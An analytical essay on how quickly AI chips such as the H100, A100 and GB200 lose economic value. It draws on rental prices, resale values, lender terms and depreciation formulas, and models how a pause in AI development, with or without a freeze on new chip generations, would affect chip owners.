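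Peak speed can understate the gain from newer chips. They can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, which is faster, and the GB200 links 72 chips closely enough to run one large model together. Kshirsagar says the GB200 runs trained models four to five times as fast as the H100, but doesn't name the test. At 1.7 times the cost, that would mean 2.3 to 2.9 times as much work per dollar, a gain of roughly 50 to 70% a year. Epoch AI's long-run estimate for AI hardware is lower, at about 30% a year per dollar, with a gain of 40% a year per watt.

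Nvidia's faster release schedule, which critics put much weight on, shortens the economic life of old chips only if progress per year speeds up. If Nvidia delivered half of a two-year improvement each year, an old chip would lose value in smaller steps but would have lost no more after two years. Nvidia introduced the A100, H100 and GB200 two years apart, then moved to a yearly schedule. Its March 2025 roadmap put the Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. The Ultra chips are improved versions of existing designs, so new designs still arrive every two years.

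### When does replacing a chip pay?

If an owner has power and space to spare, the old chip is worth running as long as

*its rent > its running cost.*

The old chip's price does not appear because its owner has already paid it. Suppose the old chip is an H100 that rents for $2.35 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run, and it competes with a GB200 that costs $54,000. To repay that price over five years with a return of about 9%, the GB200 must bring in about $14,000 a year, or $2.30 for each of the 6,100 hours it is rented. If it also costs $0.55 an hour to run, its full cost is $2.85 an hour.

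If a GB200 does four times the work of an H100 and competition brings the GB200's rent down to $2.85, an H100 can rent for only a quarter of that, or $0.71. This still covers its running cost of $0.40, so the owner leaves it on and its economic life continues, but it earns about $1,900 a year instead of $12,000.

Many data centers cannot get more electricity, and there the old chip occupies power that a new one could use. The owner should then keep the old chip only if

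*(old rent − old running cost) ÷ old power draw > (new rent − new running cost − new capital cost) ÷ new power draw.*

Both sides of the comparison are hourly earnings per kilowatt. The new chip's earnings have to cover its purchase price because the owner has not bought it yet. Suppose the H100 draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and the GB200 draws 1.8. Suppose also that customers pay $2.35 for the amount of work an H100 does in an hour, whichever chip does it.

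| Chip | Work per hour (H100 = 1) | Rent | After running and capital costs | Per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, already owned | 1 | $2.35 | $1.95 | $1.50 |
| GB200 | 2 | $4.70 | $1.85 | $1.03 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | $5.88 | $3.03 | $1.68 |
| GB200 | 4 | $9.40 | $6.55 | $3.64 |

Replacing an H100 with a GB200 becomes profitable once the GB200 does about 2.4 times as much work. Its peak speed is only 2.5 times as high, so an owner whose work speeds up by no more than that has little reason to switch. GB200 racks also need liquid cooling, and the cost of refitting the building could cancel that small gain. An owner whose work runs four times as fast on the GB200 would profit from replacing the H100 immediately, even though the old chip works perfectly and still earns $12,000 a year. A good resale price for the H100 would make replacement more attractive.

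Whether to replace a chip also depends on how long the new one is expected to last. If the owner expects the GB200 to last only three years, they have to recover its price sooner, and replacement pays only if the new chip does about 2.9 times the work of the old one. Fast obsolescence therefore gives owners some reason to keep old chips, because it makes new ones more expensive to own.

High rents can shorten an old chip's life when electricity is scarce. If a GB200 does four times the work of an H100, it is the better use of the power as long as an H100-hour sells for more than about $0.88. Below that, the new chip doesn't earn enough to justify buying it, and the owner does better to keep the H100 until its rent falls to $0.40. If new chips are scarce, the owner may be unable to buy a replacement, and high rents make the old chip more valuable. Goedecke similarly argues that in a future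 AI slump, companies without the money for new chips would keep running old ones that still cover their costs.

### A simple formula for the loss of value

Failures and better chips can be combined in one formula. If a fraction *f* of the chips dies each year, and new chips do a fraction *g* more work per dollar each year, the average rent earned by each chip originally installed after *t* years is

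*R(t) = R(0) × ((1 − f) ÷ (1 + g))^t*

The table shows how much of the original rent is left for several values of *f* and *g*.

| Yearly failures | Yearly improvement | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | None | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| 9% | None | 83% | 75% | 57% |
| 0.8% | 20% | 68% | 56% | 32% |
| 0.8% | 30% | 58% | 44% | 20% |
| 0.8% | 60% | 38% | 24% | 6% |

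At the failure rate of Delta's H100s, better chips account for almost all of the loss. Even at the 9% upper limit from Meta's training run, failures would cost an owner less than a 20% improvement rate would. During an idling-only pause, the failure rate *f* would drop to nearly zero while the improvement rate *g* stayed the same, so switching the chips off would prevent very little of the loss.

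Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, reaches a similar balance for a proposed data center in space. In the model, each megawatt of computing needs about 70 repairs or replacements of worn-out parts a year, and 323 to 349 planned upgrades. This is weak evidence, because the number of upgrades follows from Turyshev's assumed replacement intervals.

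The formula also gives the date when a chip is no longer worth running. If the example chip's rent starts at $2.35 and its running cost stays at $0.40, a surviving chip covers its running cost for another 6.7 years at 30% improvement a year, and for another 3.8 years at 60%. The chip is already two years old, so even at the faster rate it would be nearly six years old when switched off, which is about the life that the large cloud companies assume. The critics have a stronger case about how early the earnings come, because at 60% the rent falls by more than 60% in two years. A shortage of electricity could end the chip's life sooner at either rate.

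Above all, the formula leaves out demand. It holds only if companies can always add enough new chips to bring the price of work down to the new chips' cost. If demand outgrows what factories and power stations can supply, the price stays higher and old chips earn more. The H100's contract rent rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, whereas the formula, at 30% improvement a year, would have given a fall of about 10%.

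Scarcity can also make chips appear to lose value faster than they would from technical progress alone. According to Fortune, Brightman's figures show an H100 making a profit of $36,000 in its second year and losing more than $4,400 in its fourth. Unless its costs rose, its yearly revenue must have fallen by about $40,000, or $4.60 for every hour in the year. That is almost twice the hourly contract rent in March 2026. A drop that large must partly reflect the end of an exceptional shortage, so it would be a mistake to expect the same drop for chips bought at more normal prices.

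The formula also assumes that failures are equally likely at any age, which was not true of Titan. It further assumes that the old chip can do every kind of work the new one does, but an old chip with too little memory for a popular new model may lose that business all at once.

### The end of software support

Nvidia can also shorten a chip's useful life by ending support for it in CUDA, the software platform that most AI programs for its GPUs depend on. CUDA 12, released in December 2022, dropped the K80's generation more than ten years after that generation launched, though the K80 itself was only about eight years old. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped the P100's and V100's generations about nine and eight years after their respective launches.

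Existing programs keep working on an unsupported chip, but its owner must use older versions of CUDA, and popular AI libraries eventually stop releasing updates that work with those versions. New models may then need extra engineering or not run at all, and security fixes for the chip's drivers eventually stop. This may have little effect on a company that runs the same model for years, but a cloud company whose customers expect current software will have trouble renting the chip out, even if its speed and power use are still competitive.

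Eight years of software support is longer than any of the disputed accounting lives, but support starts when a chip generation launches, even if the chip is bought years later. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, according to Goedecke. If Nvidia supports them for eight years, an A100 bought in 2024 will have current software for only about four years. The support period keeps running while a chip sits idle.

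## What do rents, resale prices and loan terms say about economic life?

Companies have rented out H100s for up to four years and A100s for up to six. If AI chips had an economic life of only two or three years, as the critics believe, both should by now rent for little more than they cost to run. Rents fell steeply until late 2025, but they rose for most of 2026 even though Nvidia kept releasing better chips.

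### How rents are quoted

Published rents for the same chip differ widely because they describe different deals. A list price is the hourly rate a provider advertises to the public. Large customers negotiate discounts, and some listings attract no renters. A spot price is what renters are paying now for immediate use, so it moves quickly with shortages and gluts.

A contract price is fixed for months or years. It is usually lower than the current on-demand price, because the owner gets a guaranteed income and both sides expect newer chips to push rents down before the contract ends. If they expect hourly rents of $3, $2 and $1 over the next three years, a three-year contract at about $2 an hour is fair to both.

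In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals. Trackers that show the cheapest listing produce much lower numbers. For example, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has shown an H100 at 16 cents an hour.

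Mixing these prices can create a false trend. Part of the gap between the $3.53 list price and the $1.70 that one-year contracts fetched in October 2025 comes from comparing a list price with a contract price, so the two figures don't show that rents doubled in a year.

### The H100 and A100 since 2023

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 peak | Over $8 | Unspecified, probably on-demand |
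| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn hourly index |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn hourly index |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals |
| 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | "Implied" rental price |

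The peak and the December price come from Kshirsagar's *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP), and the contract prices come from SemiAnalysis. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports the prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November reading comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

Only prices of the same kind are comparable, but each of these series was rising. One-year contract prices had risen 38% by March 2026. Ornn's index later rose 22% in the month to 7 September, though it swung between about $2.50 and more than $3 during that month. The index of completed rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October, and the implied price rose 2.1% in the last week of November.

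The earlier fall was as fast as the critics say. Kshirsagar puts it at 70%, from over $8 to about $2.50. If the peak came in mid-2023, that is close to 40% a year, which is about what the loss-of-value formula gives when chips improve by 60% a year. But part of the fall must reflect the end of the 2023 shortage, as with Brightman's figures.

The A100 has a shorter price record. Silicon Data's index put its rent at $1.35 an hour on 17 December 2025. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026, reports that the A100's spot rent rose by 20% between March and September. Over the same six months, the on-demand providers that Ornn tracks listed 13% more A100 capacity, and the share rented rose from 74% to 90%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100 capacity in September than in March, at a higher price, six years after the chip came out.

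### Could the second-hand market absorb old chips?

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, responded in December 2025, when H100 rents were still close to their low, to Nvidia's argument that chips move down a "value cascade" from training to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE's analysts describe a similar cascade. Kshirsagar accepts that it could justify depreciating chips over five or six years, but only if there are enough buyers for used chips, new supply does not flood the market, and rents show healthy demand.

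Kshirsagar doubts there are enough buyers for older chips. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center equipment a year, and he thinks that market is a fraction of the size. Most businesses rent computing instead of buying it. A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling and networking, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies as the likely sellers.

This is a good reason to expect low resale prices. Those prices matter less to a company that keeps its old chips and rents them out, and Ornn's figures show that A100 owners were finding more customers in 2026. But the generations that are now getting old are small compared with later ones. Nvidia made about $125 billion in profit in its latest two quarters, according to figures in Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). That is more than the yearly sales that worried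 Kshirsagar. The chips sold in those quarters will be five years old in 2031, when the market will have far more old chips to absorb than it does today.

Kshirsagar illustrates the effect of new supply by comparing Nvidia with Tesla, whose price cuts on new cars made used ones lose 25 to 30% of their value a year. Nvidia does not cut its prices, but each better chip similarly lowers the value of older ones. The comparison is less damaging to the cloud companies than it sounds, because at that rate the example chip would keep 34 to 42% of its value after three years. That is closer to the 50% a six-year schedule would show at that point than to the zero a three-year schedule would show.

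His argument went untested for most of 2026 because there was no glut. 정 attributes the late-summer rise in H100 rents to companies renting H100s because they could not get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

Signs of excess supply appeared at the end of November. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who suspect some start-ups had committed to too many. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. He adds that American restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia may free up more capacity.

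These cuts were made from very high prices. At $11 an hour, a GB200 that cost $54,000 would still pay for itself in about ten months. The cuts had hardly affected the rental indexes by early December, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. It describes spot rents as steady apart from a small one-off drop, and reports that Ornn's price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months.

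Pressure on the margins of companies that rent chips may be a better warning. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that GPU rents rose in 2026 while prices fell for AI tokens, the small pieces of text that developers charge by. A company that rents chips to sell tokens can sustain this only while each chip produces more tokens than before.

Kshirsagar also argued that H100 and A100 rents had collapsed to running costs plus a small margin, and that owners were in effect giving the hardware away. That description would be right only if running costs included repaying the purchase price. At a running cost of $0.40 an hour, an H100 rented at $2.10 left its owner $1.70. Even if the running cost were twice as high, the margin would still have been larger than the cost. An A100 that cost the same to run would have left $0.95 an hour, or about $5,800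 a year. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein likewise argue that old chips rent for well above what they cost to run.

The 2026 rents therefore refute the claim that chips are barely worth running after three years. But buyers who counted on rents of $8 an hour have had to accept far less. The rents also do not rule out the oversupply Kshirsagar warned about, because the shortage that raised them meant that old chips did not have to compete with plentiful new ones.

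### Why old chips still find work

In December 2025 an A100 rented for 64% as much as an H100, although its peak speed is about a third of the H100's. Kshirsagar treats the narrow gap in rents as a sign that both had collapsed. Ornn's paper suggests another explanation, that the A100 is nearly as good for some work.

The paper looks at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their choice of hardware. Ornn combined published speed measurements with spot rents from 1 September 2026 to calculate what a renter pays per million output tokens on a fully used chip.

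| Chip | Llama-2-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 |

Llama-2-70B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The sparse gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion parameters for each token, so it needs much less arithmetic and the A100's slowness at it matters less. At these rents, the A100 was the cheapest of the four chips for the sparse model.

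The result is fragile. The A100 and H100 measurements for the sparse model come from different software setups, and the A100's cost for the dense model is an estimate. If the A100's low rent rose by more than a quarter and other chips' rents stayed the same, the B200 would be cheaper for both models. Ornn, which has an interest in an active market for old chips, does not claim to have shown that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 demand.

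The same figures also imply a much smaller efficiency gain from Blackwell chips than the roughly 25 times that Kshirsagar claims. According to 정, a B200 rented for about twice as much as an H100 in early September. If it also produced tokens at 56 to 62% of the H100's cost, it must have done between three and four times as much work. That is still more than the 2.4 times at which it pays to replace an H100 in a data center short of electricity, so Kshirsagar's argument about power holds for owners who can get new chips and have nowhere else to run them.

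More memory also lets a chip earn much more. The H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100 but much more memory, and in the late-November reading it rented for $6.88 an hour, more than twice the H100's rate.

### What long contracts imply

The price of a long contract depends on what owners and customers expect a chip to earn later. Ornn publishes estimated prices for contracts of different lengths, which the table shows as a share of the one-month price.

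| Chip | One-year contract | Five-year contract | Implied for years four and five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 93% | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 86% | 60% | 47% |
| H200 | 80% | 44% | 33% |
| B200 | 98% | 54% | 31% |
| B300 | 81% | 54% | 43% |

The last column is the price for years four and five at which a three-year contract plus those two years would cost the same as a five-year contract. For the H100, 60 months at 59.8% costs the same as 36 months at the three-year price of 68.2% plus 24 months at 47%.

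The midpoint of years four and five is four years away. If failures are rare, the earlier formula gives 47% after four years when chips improve by 20% a year, 34% when they improve by 30%, and 15% when they improve by 60%. The B200's 31% is close to the result for 30% improvement. Ornn's prices therefore imply a steady loss of value, but not a collapse after three years. A five-year A100 contract would end when the design was more than eleven years old.

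However, these are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them. Signed contracts show steeper discounts for long commitments. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay each year for a megawatt of AI computing.

| Length of commitment | Deal | Yearly price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million |
| Three years | Recent contracts of IREN, a neocloud | Over $20 million |
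| Five years | Nvidia's contract with IREN | $18.2–18.7 million |
| Five years | Average for Nscale, another neocloud | $13.45 million |
| Five years | Microsoft's contract with IREN | $9.7 million |

Some of the gap may reflect when the companies signed, since rents were lower in 2025. But the five-year prices are a quarter to just under half of the short-term price, which suggests that few people in the business expect rents to stay at $40 million a year.

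A customer who signs a five-year contract may be paying mainly for the early years, so the contract doesn't prove that the customer expects the chips to be useful for all five. At Nscale's average price, five years cost about $67 million a megawatt. At the short-term price, renting the same computing would cost that much in 20 months. If the shortage lasted 20 months, the customer would have lost nothing by signing, even if the chips were useless afterwards.

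The owner's position is more secure, as long as the customer keeps paying. But Cape Fear Advisors estimates that building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6 to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years. Microsoft's $9.7 million a year per megawatt falls inside that range, so IREN will make little profit on the deal unless it built cheaply or the equipment still earns something after the contract ends.

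### Cheap to buy, but still earning rent

Resale prices for old chips have fallen much further than rents. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s and ran language models on it for a year. In March 2026, V100s with 16 GB of memory cost about $60 each when bought in bulk, against $10,000 at launch in 2018. A100s with 40 GB sold for $1,900, against $12,000 at launch in 2020.

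Newer or better-equipped chips had kept much more of their value. Cao and colleagues also list a used A100, presumably the 80 GB version, at $5,800 and a used H100 at $18,500. They put the list price of a new H100 in 2024 at about $32,000, so the used one had kept 58% of that. For a chip bought in March 2024, a six-year schedule would leave 67% of the cost on the books in March 2026, and a three-year schedule would leave 33%. If the chip had been bought at the same price a year earlier, those figures would be 50% and zero. In both cases the used price is closer to the six-year schedule, though this is only one price.

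Cao and colleagues fitted curves to eBay prices and concluded that GPUs lose value slowly at first and then faster and faster. A slow start would suit the cloud companies, but it is an extrapolation, because the data begin only three or four years after each chip's release. The curve for the V100 also gives a price of about $700 in May 2024, when the team bought V100s for $215. Bulk buyers may pay less than eBay prices. The price the team has paid for V100s has halved roughly every year since then.

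A chip can be nearly worthless to a buyer and still be worth running, because a buyer pays only for what is left of the rent after all the other costs:

*resale price ≈ future rent − future running costs − the cost of a server and network to put the chip in*

with future amounts discounted for the wait and the risk. GPUTable's cheapest V100 rents for about 5 cents an hour. The chip draws up to 300 watts, which costs about 3 cents an hour at the electricity price used for the example chip. If customers rent it for 6,100 hours a year, the owner keeps about $140 before paying for staff, space and the rest of the server's power.

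The whole cluster would have cost $22,000 to build in March 2026, or $172 per chip, and the V100s made up only about a third of that. Earning back the $172 would take about fifteen months, even before those remaining costs, so it is not surprising that the chip's price is as low as $60. Electricity alone would use up the rent at about 18 cents a kilowatt-hour. Cao and colleagues likewise find that old chips make economic sense only where power is cheap.

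The A100 is more puzzling, because a chip that sells for $1,900 seems able to earn about $5,800 a year. Part of the reason is probably that the $1.35 rent applies to better versions with more memory. The rest is that customers are renting a working machine in a data center, with electricity, cooling and a fast network, while $1,900 buys only the chip. Where electricity is scarce, much of the rent pays for the powered slot the chip occupies.

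Rent is the better guide to economic life for an owner whose chips are already installed. Resale value matters more to someone who may have to remove the chips and sell them, such as a lender whose borrower has stopped paying.

### What lenders will accept

In August 2026 Nvidia and a group of investment firms including Blackstone, Apollo and KKR announced a $500 billion plan for loans backed by chips, modeled on aircraft financing. Nvidia said it might guarantee up to 25% of the residual value in some deals. If that means a quarter of the purchase price, Nvidia would compensate the lender if the example chip were worth less than $10,000 when the guarantee fell due. Under the six-year schedule, the chip's book value falls to $10,000 after four and a half years.

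In Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report from October, bankers and asset managers doubted that chips could serve as long-term collateral. Nvidia maintains that its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade, but one portfolio manager said Wall Street was "much more conservative". Three bankers thought Nvidia might have to guarantee every deal unless a customer with a strong credit rating had promised to pay for the computing.

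CoreWeave's borrowing costs show how much such a promise is worth. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96% of its debt carries interest of about 7%, because most of the customers behind it have top credit ratings. Investors in its ordinary bonds, which pay for the next data centers, want 15 to 16%. The chips are similar, so the difference mostly reflects who has agreed to pay for them. CoreWeave's lenders assume the chips will have no resale value after six years, which also suggests that they rely on the contracts rather than on reselling the chips.

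A lender's view of chip life matters most when no such customer backs the loan. Suppose a lender wants the example chip's yearly cash to exceed the yearly loan payment by 30%. The table shows the largest loan it could make, in dollars and as a share of the chip's $40,000 price. The lower row assumes the chip earns roughly $8,000 a year, as it would at October 2025 rents.

| Yearly cash | Repaid over 5 years at 7% | Repaid over 5 years at 15.5% | Repaid over 3 years at 7% |
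|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $37,800 (95%) | $30,600 (76%) | $24,200 (61%) |
| $8,000 | $25,200 (63%) | $20,400 (51%) | $16,100 (40%) |

A lender who counts on a chip for five years will lend more against it than one who counts on it for only three, even if the first lender charges more than twice the interest rate. Expected rents affect the size of the loan about as much as expected life does, so a lender can offer a smaller loan because it fears a glut, even if its estimate of how long chips last hasn't changed.

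Lenders tightened terms in November 2026, after technology shares fell and voters rejected data centers in many local ballots. According to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), summarizing another Reuters report, banks demanded higher interest and stronger cash flow even from some borrowers whose repayments a hyperscaler had guaranteed. Faster obsolescence cannot easily explain those demands, because the guarantee covers repayment however little the chips are worth.

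## Would a pause that also stopped new chip generations slow obsolescence?

Better chips cause most of an old chip's loss of value, so a freeze on new generations should prevent much of that loss. In the best case, the example chip would lose about 17% of its value during a two-year pause instead of about 64%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because software and AI models would keep changing during a freeze, and the freeze would have to hold wherever companies can make competitive chips. Nobody can know how much computing customers will want when the pause ends.

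### What a freeze would stop

New machines reduce the value of old ones in two ways. They make the same computing power cheaper, so nobody will pay the old price for a used machine. They can also do things that an old machine can't, such as run new software. *Why Do Computers Depreciate?* (Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, 2004) separates these two effects for personal computers.

A freeze on new chip generations would keep more capable chips off the market, but current chips could still get cheaper. Nvidia earns large profits on them and might cut its prices if a pause left it with few customers. In the earlier comparison, competition from the GB200 could push an H100's rent down to $0.71 an hour. If the GB200's price fell by a third, the H100's rent could fall to about $0.52. After running costs of $0.40, the H100's owner would keep $0.12 an hour instead of $0.31.

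The newest chips would also keep spreading if factories kept making them. Two years of production might end the shortage that raised H100 rents in 2026, even if the chips sat in warehouses until the pause ended. Suppose the stockpile raised total computing capacity to 50% above its level before the pause, and customers' total spending stayed the same. Rents would fall by a third, from $2.35 to $1.57 an hour, and the example chip's yearly income would fall by 40%, to about $7,100. Freezing production as well as new designs would prevent this. A lack of buyers would also prevent it, since few companies may want to pay for chips they are not allowed to switch on.

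Chips would keep losing software support during the pause, because Nvidia has so far ended support according to a generation's age. Geske and colleagues describe a fifteen-year-old IBM computer that could still have been used to write their paper about as well as a new laptop, if everything around it had stayed the same. But it could not run new software, and its old software did not work with new printers. Nvidia could extend support during a pause, and would have less reason to drop old chips if it had no new ones to support, but it would not be required to do so.

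AI models would change too, because researchers could still work on them with whatever computing remained. Old chips would benefit from a shift towards sparse models like the one the A100 runs so cheaply, but they would become less useful if new models needed more memory than they have or a number format they can't handle. A chip's owner may not be free to choose a suitable model, because the developer of a closed model decides where it runs. Ornn therefore forecasts long lives for old chips only if their owners remain free to run suitable models on them.

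*Photons = Tokens* (2026) predicts that as hardware improves more slowly, value will move from chips to software and model design. If so, a freeze would encourage engineers to get more out of existing chips. Their improvements would raise an old chip's rent only if they helped it more than the newest chips, or if cheaper AI led customers to use much more AI. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI assets depreciate mainly because the technical frontier advances and competitors improve. A chip freeze would stop only the part of this progress that depends on new hardware.

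### Evidence from personal computers

Economists have studied the value of used personal computers far more thoroughly than that of AI chips. Geske and colleagues compared dealers' new and used prices from 1990 to 2001 for 1,170 Compaq and Gateway models. After two years, a computer sold for about a third of its original price, although it could do the same work as when it was new. Most of the loss came from the falling price of new computing power, and most of the rest came from new capabilities. Once they accounted for these, age itself made almost no difference. They conclude that slower technical progress would make used computers lose value more slowly.

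*How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* estimates that a computer loses roughly half of its remaining value each year. In a later paper, *Time Variation in Rates of Depreciation and Price Change for Personal Computers*, Federal Reserve economists Byrne, Dunn and Pinto (2016) estimate that up to 2002 the price of a desktop of given quality fell by 39.5% a year, and that each computer lost another 12.6% a year as it aged. At those rates, a computer keeps 28% of its value after two years. If a freeze had stopped new computers from getting better and cheaper, it would have lost value only through age and kept 76%.

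The benefit may be even larger than that. Buyers pay less for an older computer partly because they expect it to become obsolete sooner, and a freeze would also delay its obsolescence.

Personal computers are the nearest thing to a test of a partial freeze, because their progress later slowed. From the mid-2000s, processor clock speeds levelled off and the price of a computer of a given quality fell more slowly. Byrne and colleagues found that used computers also lost value more slowly with age in those years.

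These results are preliminary, and buyers were moving to laptops and tablets at the same time. Around recessions the relationship reversed, with depreciation by age slowing even though quality-adjusted prices fell faster. The value of used machines therefore depends on more than technical progress. Still, the evidence supports the claim that old equipment has a longer economic life when new equipment improves more slowly.

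### The example chip with and without a freeze

There seems to be no published estimate of how a generation freeze would affect the value of AI accelerators, so the figures below are an original calculation. Suppose the example chip has four years of economic life left and would earn $12,000 after running costs in the coming year, with earnings falling by 18% a year after that. The owner receives each year's income at the end of the year and discounts it at 10% a year, so $1.10 due in a year is worth $1 today.

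An 18% fall in income is a fairly mild assumption. With running costs fixed at $0.40 an hour, it means rents fall by about 15% a year. Rents would fall that fast if new chips did about 18% more work per dollar each year, and Epoch AI's long-run estimate of that improvement is about 30% a year.

| Year from start of pause | No pause | Idling-only pause | Pause with a generation freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
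| 1 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $9,840 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $8,069 | $8,069 | $12,000 |
| 4 | $6,616 | $6,616 | $9,840 |
| 5 | – | – | $8,069 |
| 6 | – | – | $6,616 |
| Value at start of pause | $29,600 | $10,600 | $24,500 |
| Loss | – | $19,000 (64%) | $5,100 (17%) |

If a pause only idles chips, the owner loses the two best of the chip's four remaining years. When the chip restarts, it competes with better chips released during the pause, and it stops being worth running on the same date as it would have without the pause. If the pause also freezes new chip generations, the owner still receives all four years' income, but two years late, and that delay accounts for the entire 17% loss.

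The freeze saves the owner about $13,900, mostly because the chip can retire later. Suppose better chips stop arriving but the chip still has to retire on its original date, perhaps because Nvidia's software support runs out. It then earns $12,000 and $9,840 in its last two years, and the owner loses 47% of its value. Only about $5,200 of the saving comes from preserved earning power, and the other $8,700 comes from the two extra years at the end. A promise from Nvidia to extend support by the length of the pause could therefore be worth a lot to chip owners.

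The next table shows the loss as a share of the chip's value before the pause, for different pause lengths and rates at which the chip's income falls.

| Yearly fall in income | One-year pause | Two-year pause | Three-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, without a freeze | 29% | 55% | 78% |
| 18%, without a freeze | 37% | 64% | 85% |
| 30%, without a freeze | 43% | 71% | 89% |
| 40%, without a freeze | 50% | 77% | 92% |
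| Any rate, with a freeze | 9% | 17% | 25% |

When a chip's income falls faster, the freeze saves a larger share of the chip's value but nearly the same amount in dollars. For a two-year pause, the saving is about $13,500 if income falls by 30% a year and $13,100 if it falls by 40%. A chip that loses earning power quickly is worth less to begin with, so its owner has less to save.

The remaining life matters more. If the critics were right that the chip lasts only three years, it would have one year left and be worth $10,900. A two-year pause that only idled chips would destroy all of that value, whereas a freeze would limit the loss to $1,900. The freeze would save the owner of a short-lived chip a larger share of its value than the owner of a long-lived one, but less money.

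The discount rate mainly affects the loss with a freeze. In a two-year pause with a freeze, the owner would lose 13% at a rate of 7%, roughly what CoreWeave pays on most of its debt, and 25% at 15.5%, close to what investors want on its ordinary bonds. Without a freeze, the owner would lose 63% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one.

These figures assume normal demand at restart. If a backlog of work raised income by 21%, that would make up for the whole delay under a freeze. First-year rent would have to be about $2.76 an hour instead of $2.35. But AI companies might have gone bankrupt during the pause, or new rules might limit the survivors. If income were a third lower than expected, the loss would be 45% with a freeze and 76% without one. If income were 57% lower, the owner would lose as much under a freeze as in an idling-only pause with normal demand. Rent would then start at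 about $1.24 an hour, a 47% fall, which is smaller than the fall in H100 rents between 2023 and 2025.

### If design work continues

A government can more easily check whether a new chip is on sale than whether engineers are designing one. It might also permit design work to sustain its chip industry. If a two-year freeze on releases began at the end of 2026 and design work continued, Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and Feynman chips could both be ready for sale when the freeze ended.

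The owner's loss would then depend on how much of the postponed progress reached the market at restart.

| Progress that reaches the market at restart | Loss on the example chip |
|---|---|
| None | $5,100 (17%) |
| One year's worth | $12,600 (43%) |
| Two years' worth | $19,000 (64%) |

With one year's worth of chip improvements, the chip would skip the year in which it earns $12,000 and earn $9,840 in its first year after the pause. With two years' worth, it would be no better off than after a pause that only idled existing chips.

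Even with finished designs, manufacturers that had not been allowed to stockpile the new chips would need time to produce them, and data centers would need time to install them. Suppose this took a year, after which the market looked as it would have without a freeze. The example chip would earn $12,000 in the first year after the pause and $6,616 in the second, and its owner would lose 54%. So a freeze that delayed only production would still save the owner about $3,000.

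Obsolescence might catch up quickly once production of the new chips began. A manufacturer allowed to make two postponed generations at once would probably concentrate on the better one, so customers would skip a generation. Normally, an old chip competes with the intermediate design for a while before the best one becomes common.

The improvement could also be much larger than an 18% yearly fall in income implies. *Photons = Tokens* cites Nvidia for roughly fivefold gains per generation in inference throughput, the amount of work a chip does when it runs finished models. If a new chip did five times the work of the example chip and rented for no more than $2.35 an hour, competition would eventually push the example chip's rent down to $0.47 an hour, leaving only about $430 a year after running costs. Scarcity could delay that drop for years, as it has for the H100.

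Resale prices could fall well before the new chips arrived. During an earlier period of export controls, H100 prices on China's black market dropped as supply improved and buyers prepared for the H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China*. Supply and anticipation both played a part, so the case does not show how much of the drop came from anticipation. But during a freeze, buyers would pay less for an idle chip if Feynman was among the designs waiting for the restart.

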